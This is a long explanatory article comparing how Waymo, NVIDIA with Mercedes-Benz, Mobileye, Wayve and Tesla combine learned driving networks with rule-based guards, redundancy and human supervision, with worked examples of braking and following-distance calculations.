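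Rivers objects on different grounds. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes, but Rivers notes that its cars struggle with things most people do reliably, such as stopping when a police officer tells them to. The DMV also based its order on the cars' behavior rather than their crash record, treating repeated entry into work zones as a hazard even before anyone is hurt.

Waymo has answered such criticism by defending its overall record while accepting that particular behaviour needs fixing. Claims Journal reported that, after the November recalls, the company repeated its claim that its technology outperforms "statistically comparable human benchmarks". When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its vehicles have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He also said, in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix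 illegal school bus passing* (2025), that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

A more useful comparison would be how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass a stopped school bus, per bus encountered. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the human rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives neither those rates nor Waymo's own.

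## NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz: two driving systems in one car

NVIDIA, the chip company, also develops driving software for carmakers. Its first complete system is for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, which can follow a whole navigation route through a city while the driver supervises. Unlike a Waymo, which has one learned driving system and a validation layer that checks its proposed path, the CLA has two complete driving systems: a large neural network and a more traditional program. Another component decides which one controls the car.

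### What Halos covers

NVIDIA uses the name Halos for almost all of its vehicle safety work, and there is also a version for robots. When it launched in March 2025, Halos included chips with hundreds of built-in safety mechanisms, an operating system, tools for filtering undesirable behaviour out of training data, simulators, and a laboratory that inspects how other companies integrate their products with NVIDIA's. The vehicle software is now a package called Halos OS, which NVIDIA divides into four layers.

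| Layer | What it provides | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Halos Core | An operating system that keeps safety-critical programs apart from the rest | A fault in one program spreading to the vehicle's controls |
| Halos SDK | Middleware, the software that connects driving programs to the sensors and the vehicle | Late data, unhandled errors and problems when a carmaker changes a sensor |
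| Halos Applications | Rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking | Dangerous driving decisions |
| Halos Infra | Training, simulation and testing in data centres | Releasing a model that drives badly |

Only Halos Applications can correct a driving decision on the road. Ksenia Se, who wrote about a test ride in San Francisco for the newsletter Turing Post, found that NVIDIA also uses "Halos" more narrowly, for the traditional driving system beside the neural network. A car described as having Halos might therefore have a certified chip, a program that blocks illegal turns, or both.

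Safety-certified code can still run a neural network that misreads a junction. Halos Core meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, made a broader claim in his January 2026 keynote, saying that every line of code in the Mercedes was "safety certified" (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). On its product page for DRIVE AV, the driving software in the CLA, NVIDIA describes the traditional system as "safety-certified" but not the neural one.

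### Rules that an engineer can read

NVIDIA describes the functions in Halos Applications as "deterministic, rule-based". Deterministic means that the same inputs always give the same output. Neural networks can also be deterministic, so "rule-based" is the more important term. An engineer can read a rule and work out in advance what it will do.

Automatic emergency braking follows such a rule. In its simplest form, it divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and brakes hard if the result is below a set limit. A car 20 metres from a stopped lorry and approaching at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) will hit it in 1.3 seconds if it doesn't brake. The car needs 14 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared, so the program must start braking within about 0.4 seconds to avoid a collision. Production systems are more elaborate, but they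 also act late to avoid braking needlessly.

Like the rules in Waymo's validation layer, this one works only if the car's perception has detected the lorry, and that perception probably involves trained networks. NVIDIA calls the traditional driving system its "classical stack", but "classical" probably refers more to the system's structure than to an absence of learning. The system has separate modules for perceiving, predicting and planning, and engineers can inspect what passes between them.

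Other functions in the layer, such as lane departure and blind spot warnings, only alert the driver, so they protect people only if someone is there to react. The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and NVIDIA credits the car's active safety features with part of that result. The rating is useful outside evidence of how functions like emergency braking perform in standard tests, but it is little evidence of how well the car chooses between its two driving systems.

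### How control passes between the two systems

The neural network belongs to Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models for driving that also write out what they are about to do and why. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, combines an 8.2-billion-parameter backbone, NVIDIA's vision-language model Cosmos-Reason2, with a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert. Huang argues that nobody can record every situation a car will meet, but most strange situations break down into ordinary ones, so a model that can reason about them should cope.

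In the keynote, Huang described an arrangement that works roughly as follows:

1. Alpamayo takes in the camera images and produces a path, with its reasons.
2. The classical stack runs at the same time. Huang called it "fully traceable", meaning that engineers can follow a decision back to what caused it.
3. A "policy and safety evaluator" judges whether Alpamayo can handle the present situation safely and with high confidence.
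4. If so, Alpamayo drives.
5. If not, the classical stack takes over.

Huang estimated that NVIDIA spent six or seven years building the second stack. He said the company kept it because, however skilled Alpamayo is, "nobody knows until you drive it forever" whether it is perfectly safe. His concern was the difficulty of proving safety, and he did not mention any particular fault in Alpamayo's driving. The same uncertainty applies to driving skills learned from recordings and to judgement inherited from the backbone.

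Huang's evaluator is an arbitrator, because it decides which system drives. Other accounts of the same software differ. During Se's ride, NVIDIA gave the example of a junction with a "no right on red" sign, where the neural network might detect a gap in the traffic and plan to turn. The classical stack would detect the sign and block the turn, which makes it a checker. In a third version, which RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) attributes to NVIDIA, the car compares the two systems' paths and takes the safest and most comfortable one, usually the neural network's.

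One car could do all of this by first rejecting illegal paths and then choosing a driving system or a path from what remains. But a checker and an arbitrator miss different mistakes. Suppose Alpamayo fails to detect a parked van and plans a path through it with high confidence. A checker with its own view of the road would reject the path, while an arbitrator that relies on Alpamayo's confidence would accept it.

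If the car met the burning vehicle from the Waymo example, a checker would let it drive past unless someone had written a rule about fire. Alpamayo might be unsure what to do, and an arbitrator could respond to that uncertainty without a fire rule. This is an advantage, but the classical stack would then be driving, and it probably has no rule about fire either, so it might take the same clear lane. The handover helps only if the classical stack responds to it cautiously, for instance by slowing down and alerting the driver.

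### How the evaluator could know when to distrust Alpamayo

A Simplex monitor only has to test physical quantities such as position and speed. A confidence-based evaluator has a harder task, because it has to detect when a very capable network is about to be wrong.

The most obvious source of information is the network itself. It can attach a probability to its path, or produce several paths for the evaluator to compare. This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 paths rated 99% likely to be safe really are. Engineers can measure calibration on familiar scenes, but they have the least data on strange ones, where a network that mistakes a mural of a road for a real road may still rate its path as very likely to be safe.

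Alpamayo's written reasons might also help, since a muddled explanation could be a warning sign. But Se asks how much of such an explanation reflects how the model made its decision, and how much the model makes up afterward. The same doubt applies to EMMA's explanations.

A comparison with the classical stack would be more independent. NVIDIA describes that stack as having its own perception and planning, so it may detect a cyclist whom Alpamayo has missed. Huang spoke of the two stacks "mirroring each other", which would suit such a comparison. But the evaluator could not hand over control whenever the two plans differed, because one good driver behind a delivery van may wait while another goes round it, and both may be right. It would have to look for differences that affect safety, such as a path through space that the other stack has marked as occupied.

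The stacks' hardware is also less separate than their software. Both use the same cameras and radars, and the CLA has no lidar. They may also share a chip. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single NVIDIA Orin processor, while Huang spoke of two. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* gives the computer's capacity as up to 254 trillion operations a second, the rating of one Orin. If there is only one chip, its failure would stop both stacks, and the driver would have to take over.

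Even a good warning signal helps only if the classical stack then drives better than Alpamayo would have. Suppose that Alpamayo alone would make ten dangerous errors in 10,000 hours, and that the evaluator flags it as unreliable for 500 of those hours, which include eight of the errors. Handing over prevents those eight and leaves two, but the classical stack now has to drive 500 hours of the hardest situations. If it makes three dangerous errors in them, the total falls from ten to five. If it makes eight, the total is still ten, and if it makes twelve, the total rises to fourteen and the car is more dangerous than it was with Alpamayo alone.

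This could happen because modular systems can be brittle. Se explains that each module passes on a simplified version of the scene, so what the earlier modules discard never reaches the planner. This is partly why the industry turned to end-to-end networks. The classical stack doesn't have to drive well in such cases if it only has to slow down and keep its lane, but stopping in the middle of a junction can also be dangerous.

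Huang values Alpamayo's reasoning most in rare situations, but those are also where an evaluator based on confidence is most likely to take control away from it. The reasoning and the evaluator can work together if Alpamayo is rightly confident about strange scenes that it can break down into familiar ones. If it isn't, the knowledge it inherited from its backbone will have little influence in the rare situations where NVIDIA most wants to use it. Waymo largely avoids this problem because its VLM only advises the driver about unusual scenes and never controls the car.

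### What NVIDIA has published about testing

NVIDIA has published much more about testing driving software than about the evaluator. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes a process that starts with a numerical requirement. One example limits serious conflicts at junctions without protected turns to one per 20,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours of driving without a failure, in the same mix of conditions customers will meet.

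Much of the testing then happens in simulation. NVIDIA's tools rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions, so the software can take a different path from the real car's. Engineers can delay a crossing car by a second or add a vehicle that blocks the view. To check how realistic the simulator is, they re-run a real drive with the same software and sensor data and measure where the result diverges from the original. Programs search the simulated drives for failures, people review what the programs flag, and the results determine what to fix or test next. After release, data from customers' cars show whether the predicted failure rates were right.

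This process could test the evaluator directly. Topan and colleagues designed it so that engineers can swap one version of the driving software for another without changing the rest of the test. NVIDIA could run the same 60,000 hours with Alpamayo alone, with the classical stack alone, and with the evaluator choosing between them, then count the dangerous situations in which the evaluator chose the worse system.

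The framework contains no such comparison and no results for any particular car. Its sample requirements cover emergency braking, false braking, collisions at junctions and camera errors, but set no limit on missed or unnecessary handovers. NVIDIA does not explain in the framework or on its product pages how the evaluator measures confidence, how often the classical stack takes over, or when control returns to Alpamayo. The timing of that return matters if a handover happens halfway through a lane change.

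Topan and colleagues mention one remedy that needs no measure of confidence. If the software misses its target at a certain kind of junction, the carmaker can have the car ask the driver to take over there. An evaluator could similarly use a list of situations in which Alpamayo has done poorly in tests. Engineers can check such a list easily, but it covers only the weaknesses they have already found.

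### Whether Alpamayo drives the CLA

NVIDIA writes on its DRIVE AV page that Alpamayo "is deployed" in the neural half of the software, and Huang promised to keep updating the Mercedes with new versions. Se quotes an NVIDIA disclaimer that the Alpamayo models anyone can download, by contrast, are not a full driving stack, lack critical sensor inputs and redundant safety mechanisms, and have not had the validation a car needs. Developers use them mainly for research and as teacher models, from which they distil smaller networks for vehicles.

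The CLA therefore most likely runs a smaller, distilled model related to the open models, though NVIDIA does not identify the version. It is also unclear whether the network in the car writes out its reasoning as it drives, because NVIDIA told Se only that it turns sensor readings into a path. As with Waymo's driver, distillation may remove some of what the backbone learned, and Se lists how much remains as an open question.

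Alpamayo 2 narrows the gap between the open models and the software in cars. In August 2026, PC Format (*NVIDIA udostępnia Alpamayo 2 Super*, 2026) reported that companies could now use the Super version commercially without further permission. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作*, 2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller, two-billion-parameter version announced in October. NVIDIA designed it to interpret scenes and plan paths inside the car ten times a second, about three times as often as the fast variant of EMMA. But Edge is for Thor, the successor to the Orin chip in today's CLA.

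NVIDIA also announced AlpaJudge, which grades the reasoning in explanations of driving and filters out poor ones. It appears to be a tool for preparing training data, not the evaluator that Huang described.

### Where the system is available, and the driver's part in it

Mercedes-Benz sells the feature as MB.Drive Assist Pro. In January, Huang expected it to reach American roads in the first quarter of 2026, Europe in the second and Asia later in the year. The rollout has taken longer. Langness (2026) reported in mid-November, in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, that selected customers in California were getting it that week. La Rocco wrote in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that a similar programme was to begin in two German cities at the end of the year.

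| Market | Software partner | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NVIDIA | Early access in California. Mercedes-Benz plans general release in the first half of 2027; Langness reports nationwide availability by the end of 2027 |
| Germany | NVIDIA | Early access planned for Stuttgart and Munich, with orders from the first half of 2027. In October Mercedes-Benz expected approval for city driving soon |
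| China | Momenta | On sale since the launch of the new CLA |

La Rocco counts China among the places where the NVIDIA system has already launched, but Mercedes-Benz credits the Chinese version to Momenta, a local company. Customer experience there is therefore not evidence about Alpamayo or NVIDIA's evaluator. So far, there is little evidence about the NVIDIA version beyond test rides.

The system is Level 2 on the industry's automation scale. NVIDIA calls it "Level 2++", a term with no standard definition. The car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. The driver is therefore a further guard, and can adjust the steering without switching the system off. Unlike a rule-based program, a person knows what a burning car or a police officer's gesture means.

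Reporters' rides show how this guard works in practice, but there are too few of them to give a failure rate. Se noticed brief hesitation and some "ghost braking" (braking for no visible reason). During one difficult merge, Ali Kani, NVIDIA's vice president of automotive, thought the driver might have to take over, but the car found a gap. In central Berlin, La Rocco's car dealt with manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and temporary road markings without help, but it turned right a little too briskly across a cycle lane. Neither the software's guards nor the person at the wheel stopped the turn, and a cyclist had to swerve to avoid a collision. Nobody can tell from outside the car which stack was driving at that moment.

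Human supervision has limits even when the driver is attentive. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in the second and a half a driver might take to notice a mistake and brake. A system that rarely goes wrong also gives its driver little reason to stay alert. NVIDIA still seems to rely on the driver. In Topan and colleagues' junction example, the limit of one in 20,000 hours applies only to conflicts that are not "generally controllable", which presumably excludes those a driver could be expected to resolve.

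### Plans for cars without a supervising driver

A Level 4 car must handle its own failures within the area and conditions it is designed for, with nobody ready to take the wheel. In October 2026, at a conference in Berlin, NVIDIA announced several European programmes aimed at this level. The ride-hailing company Bolt plans to deploy at least 25,000 Lucid cars with NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving software, and to start collecting data in Madrid in 2027 if regulators agree. Mercedes-Benz is extending its work with NVIDIA to Levels 3 and 4. Volvo Cars is adopting Alpamayo, and the Swedish company Einride is using NVIDIA's platform for driverless lorries. Potter points out in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of these is yet a full commercial service on public roads.

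The hardware for Level 4 has much more redundancy than the CLA's. NVIDIA's Hyperion 10 design has two Thor chips, 14 cameras, nine radars and a lidar, so the car can keep driving if a chip or a sensor fails. The lidar would also help a checker detect obstacles that the cameras miss. But a spare chip, like Waymo's duplicate computer, doesn't help when a working network gets a scene wrong. At Level 4, the classical stack also has to bring the car to a safe state without a driver's help.

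At the same conference, NVIDIA presented Halos SAFE, which covers much the same ground as the framework by Topan and colleagues. It links simulation, tests on real hardware, road trials and monitoring of cars in use, so that regulators can trace each safety claim to particular tests. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, helped develop the procedures. It has also assessed NVIDIA's safety management planning for Level 4, meaning how NVIDIA intends to work, not how safely a car drives.

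NVIDIA also wants other developers to use its guards. Xinzhou Wu, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, says in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) that Halos OS provides guardrails for models that developers put on the company's platform. He hopes NVIDIA will earn a share of the revenue from every autonomous mile. Emergency braking can work with any of these models because it depends on the obstacle and the car's speed. A confidence measure tuned to Alpamayo would need retuning and retesting for a different model, and probably after each major update to Alpamayo.

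## Mobileye, Wayve and Tesla: how much of driving should be learned

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, writes some driving rules into its software by hand. Wayve, a British start-up, and Tesla want one neural network to learn the whole task, from camera images to the car's path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the industry as shifting towards this approach. All three companies depend heavily on neural networks, but they disagree about whether hand-written rules should limit what the networks do.

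### Learning from drivers who roll through stop signs

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, set out their objection to imitation learning in a slide presentation, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. A network trained by imitation learns to predict the path a human driver would take next, given the preceding video. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping, so a network that predicts people well will predict a rolling stop too. Imitation therefore favours what is "common & incorrect", such as rolling stops and pushing into queues, over what is "rare & correct". Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz call this the "AV alignment problem" (AV stands for autonomous vehicle).

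Suppose 70% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 30% stop. The best possible predictor gives the rolling stop a probability of 70%. If the car always takes the most likely path, it never stops completely, which makes it worse than the drivers it learned from. If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, it rolls through 70% of the time. More recordings of the same drivers would make the 70% estimate more precise without improving the driving.

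The obvious remedy is to delete the rolling stops before training. A short program could find every recorded stop sign and keep only the drives in which the car's speed reached zero. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that his company can tell from human driving data when a driver goes from "helpfully assertive" to "unhelpfully aggressive". The Mobileye slides describe filtering the data as moving the "glue code", the hand-written code that connects learned components, from the car to the preparation of the data. That description is accurate, because somebody still has to define a correct stop, but it implies that imitation can produce correct driving if the examples are correct. Filtering is harder for rude merging, because whether a merge is rude depends on how much room there was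 and whether another driver had to brake.

Reinforcement learning is a stronger remedy. A developer can penalise rolling stops in simulation even if every human driver makes them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz themselves point out that chatbot developers use human feedback to separate correct answers from common ones. Wayve was already using reinforcement learning inside a small learned simulator in 2018. Mobileye relies on it too. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the company trains its planning among many simulated road users and can run a billion hours of this training overnight.

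The rolling-stop argument therefore works against pure imitation, but is much weaker once training also includes a good reward. Engineers who write that reward must define correct driving, and human raters who supply it may roll through stop signs themselves. Training also only makes bad behaviour less frequent, whereas a checker in the car tests every path, including those in scenes that training never covered.

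In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of expert driving and added a simple rule-based fallback layer to check its plans. The layer cut collisions by 95% compared with the planner alone, and the combined system drove a real car through downtown San Francisco. But 300 hours is very little by today's standards, and a better planner would leave fewer collisions for the rules to prevent.

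### Rare scenes and the price of more data

In *Driving The Long Tail* (May 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a different argument, about situations that drivers seldom meet. Their example is a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. A network might get this scene wrong every time, but the scene is so rare that the mistake adds almost nothing to the average error that training reduces, and the car's average time between failures may still look good.

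A companion article, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), estimates how much more data it would take to fix such mistakes through data alone. In large language models, error falls roughly as *T*^(−0.1) or more slowly, where *T* is the number of training examples. At that rate, cutting the error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain the slow progress with a small mathematical model. A rare scene with probability *p* appears about *pT* times in *T* examples, and each appearance moves the network in the right direction. Ordinary scenes often have several correct actions, but the recording shows only one, so these scenes move the network back and forth at random. The total random movement grows with the square root of *T*. The network learns the rare scene reliably only when *T* exceeds about 1/(*d*·*p*²),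 where *d* is the number of input dimensions. A scene ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data.

The figure of 10²⁰ should not be taken as a forecast for cars, because it extrapolates a curve from language models, whose error in predicting text is not a crash rate. The mathematical model is also a tiny network trained on examples in random order, whereas developers can choose their examples. Mobileye does so with Meteor, an AI agent built around a vision-language model, which analyzes another network's failures and proposes a description such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". It then finds or generates more scenes of that kind, checks whether the failure recurs, and adds the scenes to the training data. Kendall says Wayve similarly searches its data for unusual scenes and for those its system handles badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that their analysis "does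 not mean end-to-end learning can't work". Their analysis is a good argument against simply collecting more of the same data, which Wayve doesn't propose to do.

Meteor also uses knowledge inherited from a pretrained model, which Mobileye trusts to recognise a pedestrian whose legs are hidden. Mobileye uses that knowledge in the data centre, where a second test can catch a wrong guess before anyone gets hurt.

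### A following distance that a car can calculate

The hand-written part of Mobileye's driving decisions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can promise never to be in a collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway has no escape if its neighbour swerves. RSS has a narrower aim, which is that the car should never cause a collision. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

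- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something other drivers give, and never take it by force.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the paper works out the smallest gap that is safe in a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as *b*_max. The car behind takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it may even be accelerating at a rate *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*_min. If the rear car is travelling at *v*_r and the front car at *v*_f, the minimum distance is

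*v*_r·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v*_r + *ρ*·*a*)²/(2·*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2·*b*_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Take a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) behind one at 15, with a response time of half a second, possible acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
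| Extra travel if it is accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 21² ÷ 8 | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 15² ÷ 16 | −14.1 m |
| Minimum safe gap | | 51.3 m |

When the gap falls below 51.3 metres, the car may carry on for at most the response time, and must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe gaps correspond to the recovery region in the Simplex architecture, and the prescribed braking corresponds to the simple controller. The car calculates a separate limit for each surrounding vehicle and obeys the strictest, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

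Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying the rule never hits the car in front, as long as their assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for motion along a lane with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines. Neither proof depends on how the car chooses its path when the gap is safe, so a neural network of any size can make that choice.

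The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. The 51-metre gap takes 2.6 seconds to cover at 20 metres per second, and most of it comes from assuming that the rear car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared. If the rear car is sure to brake at 8, the minimum drops to about 24 metres, or 1.2 seconds. A larger gap is safer, but other drivers are more likely to move into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed rates, because these determine how much risk everyone on the road accepts to keep traffic flowing.

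### Where RSS stops protecting

The guarantee fails if the front car stops faster than *b*_max allows. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, 51.3 metres ahead, a rear car braking at only 4 metres per second squared would hit it at 10.6 metres per second. If the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops with more than 13 metres to spare, so the cautious assumption about its own brakes leaves some margin. On ice the car may not be able to brake at either rate, and it can allow for this only if it detects the ice.

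Like other rule-based guards, RSS depends on what the car has perceived. In its published safety methodology, Mobileye targets zero failures in driving decisions but handles perception separately, with the goal of keeping errors rare.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several guard designs in simulation. The RSS guard had to brake at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, and left the car unable to continue its journey whenever an object remained in front. Designs that could switch to another planner could often keep driving, and more gently. The tests concerned mistakes by the planner that RSS was guarding, so they provide little evidence about the comfort of a car whose planner seldom errs.

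RSS would not catch the rolling stop, because a car that rolls past a stop sign at an empty junction comes too close to nobody. In its slides, Mobileye credits RSS with separating correct from incorrect driving, but its *RSS Explained* lists stop signs among the explicit rules of the road, which it describes as easy to program, and reserves RSS for implicit rules such as following distance. Preventing rolling stops, the company's best-known objection to imitation learning, therefore requires a separate hand-written rule. The school buses that Waymo's cars passed are a similar case. The RSS rule on limited visibility might slow a car beside a stopped bus, but it would not make the car wait until the stop arm folded away.

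### Primary, guardian and fallback

RSS deals with bad decisions. DVN's *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, an account of Shashua's talk at the 2025 CES trade show, describes how Mobileye handles other kinds of error. Functional safety covers broken hardware and software bugs. Testing under ISO 21448 covers mistakes that engineers can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road. Mobileye relies on redundancy for rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce.

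Redundancy is simple when the answer is yes or no. If a camera, a radar and a lidar each decide whether to brake, the car can follow any two that agree. But three systems asked where the lane runs may draw three slightly different lines, and then there is no majority to follow. Mobileye's solution is Primary-Guardian-Fallback:

1. The primary predicts where the lane is.
2. The guardian checks whether that prediction is valid.
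3. If it is, the car uses it.
4. If not, the car uses the separate prediction of the fallback.

A single error never makes the combination fail. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its prediction and the car uses the fallback, which is right. If only the guardian is wrong, it rejects a good prediction and the car uses another good one. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state this as a theorem: if each system fails with probability *ε*, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability proportional to *ε*². If each system errs once in 1,000 decisions, the chance that any given pair errs together is one in a million. There are three pairs, so the combination errs at most about three times in a million.

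As with every guard, the result depends on how independent the systems' errors are. Mobileye tries to make shared errors less likely by building one perception system on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar. In its slides, Mobileye argues that a single network fed by all the sensors would waste this variety, because training would favor the sensors that are easiest to learn from and neglect the rest. Mobileye proves this for a small artificial example, so the concern is plausible for large driving networks, but the proof doesn't establish that they have this problem.

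Mobileye also has an end-to-end component, an extra output on one of its networks that produces control commands directly. The slides call this acceptable as a redundant component that fails comparatively often, but Mobileye objects to giving such a network sole authority over the car.

### Judgement outside the safety-critical part

In January 2026 Shashua described a further division, between Fast Think and Slow Think. Fast Think steers and brakes dozens of times a second and handles immediate safety. Slow Think interprets unusual scenes more slowly. Schwiger gives the example of a police officer who blocks a lane and signals a car to wait. A safety system will avoid hitting the officer, but the car needs Slow Think to recognise the signal as an instruction.

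Slow Think changes the planner's priorities, for instance so that it avoids overtaking or gives way more readily, but never steers. The vision-language model in a Waymo similarly sends hints to another network. Mobileye does not class Slow Think as safety-critical, so the layer could run on less strictly controlled hardware, or even in the cloud.

A safety guarantee cannot rest on Slow Think, because Slow Think is allowed to be late or absent. If it misreads the officer's signal and the road ahead is clear, RSS will permit the car to drive on. Mobileye treats understanding such signals as a way to drive more appropriately, but in this scene people's safety may also depend on it.

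Outside reviewers have not assessed how much of driving should be learned. In March 2026, after a year-long review, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 driving. Mobileye (2026) announced the recommendation in May, writing in the headline that TÜV SÜD "certifies" its approach to safety. The review covered the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities under EU Regulation 2022/1426, and TÜV SÜD did not certify RSS or a car.

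### Why Tesla and Wayve reject written rules

Tesla used to build its driving software from separate modules because they were easier to debug. In a post that qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explains that it stopped because "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and learning them from data is easier. For example, how long a car should wait behind a delivery van before crossing the centre line to pass it depends on the oncoming traffic, the width of the road and whether the van's driver is climbing back in, and no engineer will list every combination. Elluswamy also considers the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning badly defined. An end-to-end network can learn what information to carry across them.

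The Mobileye executives had already replied in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023), arguing that how a car balances safety against usefulness must be transparent so that society can have a say through regulation. RSS gives a regulator a handful of numbers to set, and nobody can find equivalent numbers in a trained network. But those numbers cover distances and braking, so they would not help much with the delivery van, where Elluswamy's argument is strongest. For a stop sign, though, the law already sets the rule, and learning it from drivers who break it seems a poor idea.

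Kendall's main reason is generalisation. Every drive includes something new, so a car must cope with scenes that neither its programmers nor its training data anticipated. On a drive that day, his car had met a road worker unrolling some kind of carpet near a pedestrian crossing, and it had to work out whether it could pass. He also reports that Wayve's car edges forward at junctions with a blocked view until it can see, and slows down in London fog, though nobody programmed it to do either. Mobileye has a written rule for limited visibility, while Wayve's car learned similar behaviour in training. This shows that learning can produce caution, but not how reliably.

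Wayve's best evidence for its approach is how quickly it can move to new places. Four months after it first drove in Tokyo and first worked with a particular Nissan, it was giving journalists rides in that car. When it moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local data to come within 10% of its best performance. By Kendall's account, safety and smoothness carried over almost unchanged to every country, while navigation, road signs and local driving customs needed more work. These results, which Wayve measured itself, suggest that the ability to avoid collisions transfers better than the ability to interpret a scene.

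Kendall is sceptical of hybrids that combine written rules with a learned driver, as NVIDIA does in the CLA. He says they "can get the worst of both worlds" or simply add cost and complexity. But he does not think training alone will ensure safety. He says developers "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an end-to-end architecture that is also functionally safe, with a robust safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car behaves safely). This is much closer to Mobileye's position than the slogans suggest, though they still disagree about what should catch a hallucination when one occurs.

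### The guards that remain

Wayve has made only part of its approach public. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but reports finding no explanation of it. A 2024 Wayve post describes an "Emergency Reflex" that the company improves with simulation and could feed with additional sensors. If the two are the same, Wayve trains its guard instead of coding it by hand. Such a guard may react well, but it is as hard to verify as the rest of the network. Understanding AI expects Wayve to need more components that engineers can test separately, for much the same reasons that led Waymo to reject a single network.

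For now, the main guard in a Wayve car is the human driver. Jürgen Dickmann, an independent engineer, rode in one near Stuttgart in December 2025. He reports in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that the system was still supervised, and that the driver was responsible for monitoring it and stepping in. Wayve also puts new software through what Kendall calls "safety licensing" before it goes on the road.

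Tesla relies on its drivers in the same way in the cars it sells, whose system is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its taxis also began with human supervision. The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so only remote staff can intervene. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports to NHTSA. A remote operator can help a car that is stuck or confused but would struggle to prevent a crash that develops in one second. Remote advice can also be wrong, as when an agent wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

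Automatic emergency braking is standard on the Model Y that Tesla uses as a taxi and on the Ford Mustang Mach-E in which Dickmann rode. It is the kind of written rule that Tesla and Wayve avoid in their driving networks. Neither company has said much about how it works alongside the network, so it is hard to tell whether it acts as an independent guard or whether the network has taken over its job.

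### Services and safety data in late 2026

Mobileye and Wayve have produced little public evidence on driverless safety because neither yet runs a large driverless service. Mobileye's self-driving system accounts for more than 60% of the valid Level 4 permits in Germany, according to Mobileye (2026), but the permits are for testing. In June the company announced plans for its own robotaxi business. Wayve's first mass-produced system is due in Nissan cars in Japan in the 2027 financial year. Dickmann, who has worked on automated driving for two decades, was sceptical before his ride but cautiously optimistic afterwards, as the car had handled narrow old streets and a family at a zebra crossing. He met no heavy rain, snow or low sun, and one morning is too short to measure how often a system fails.

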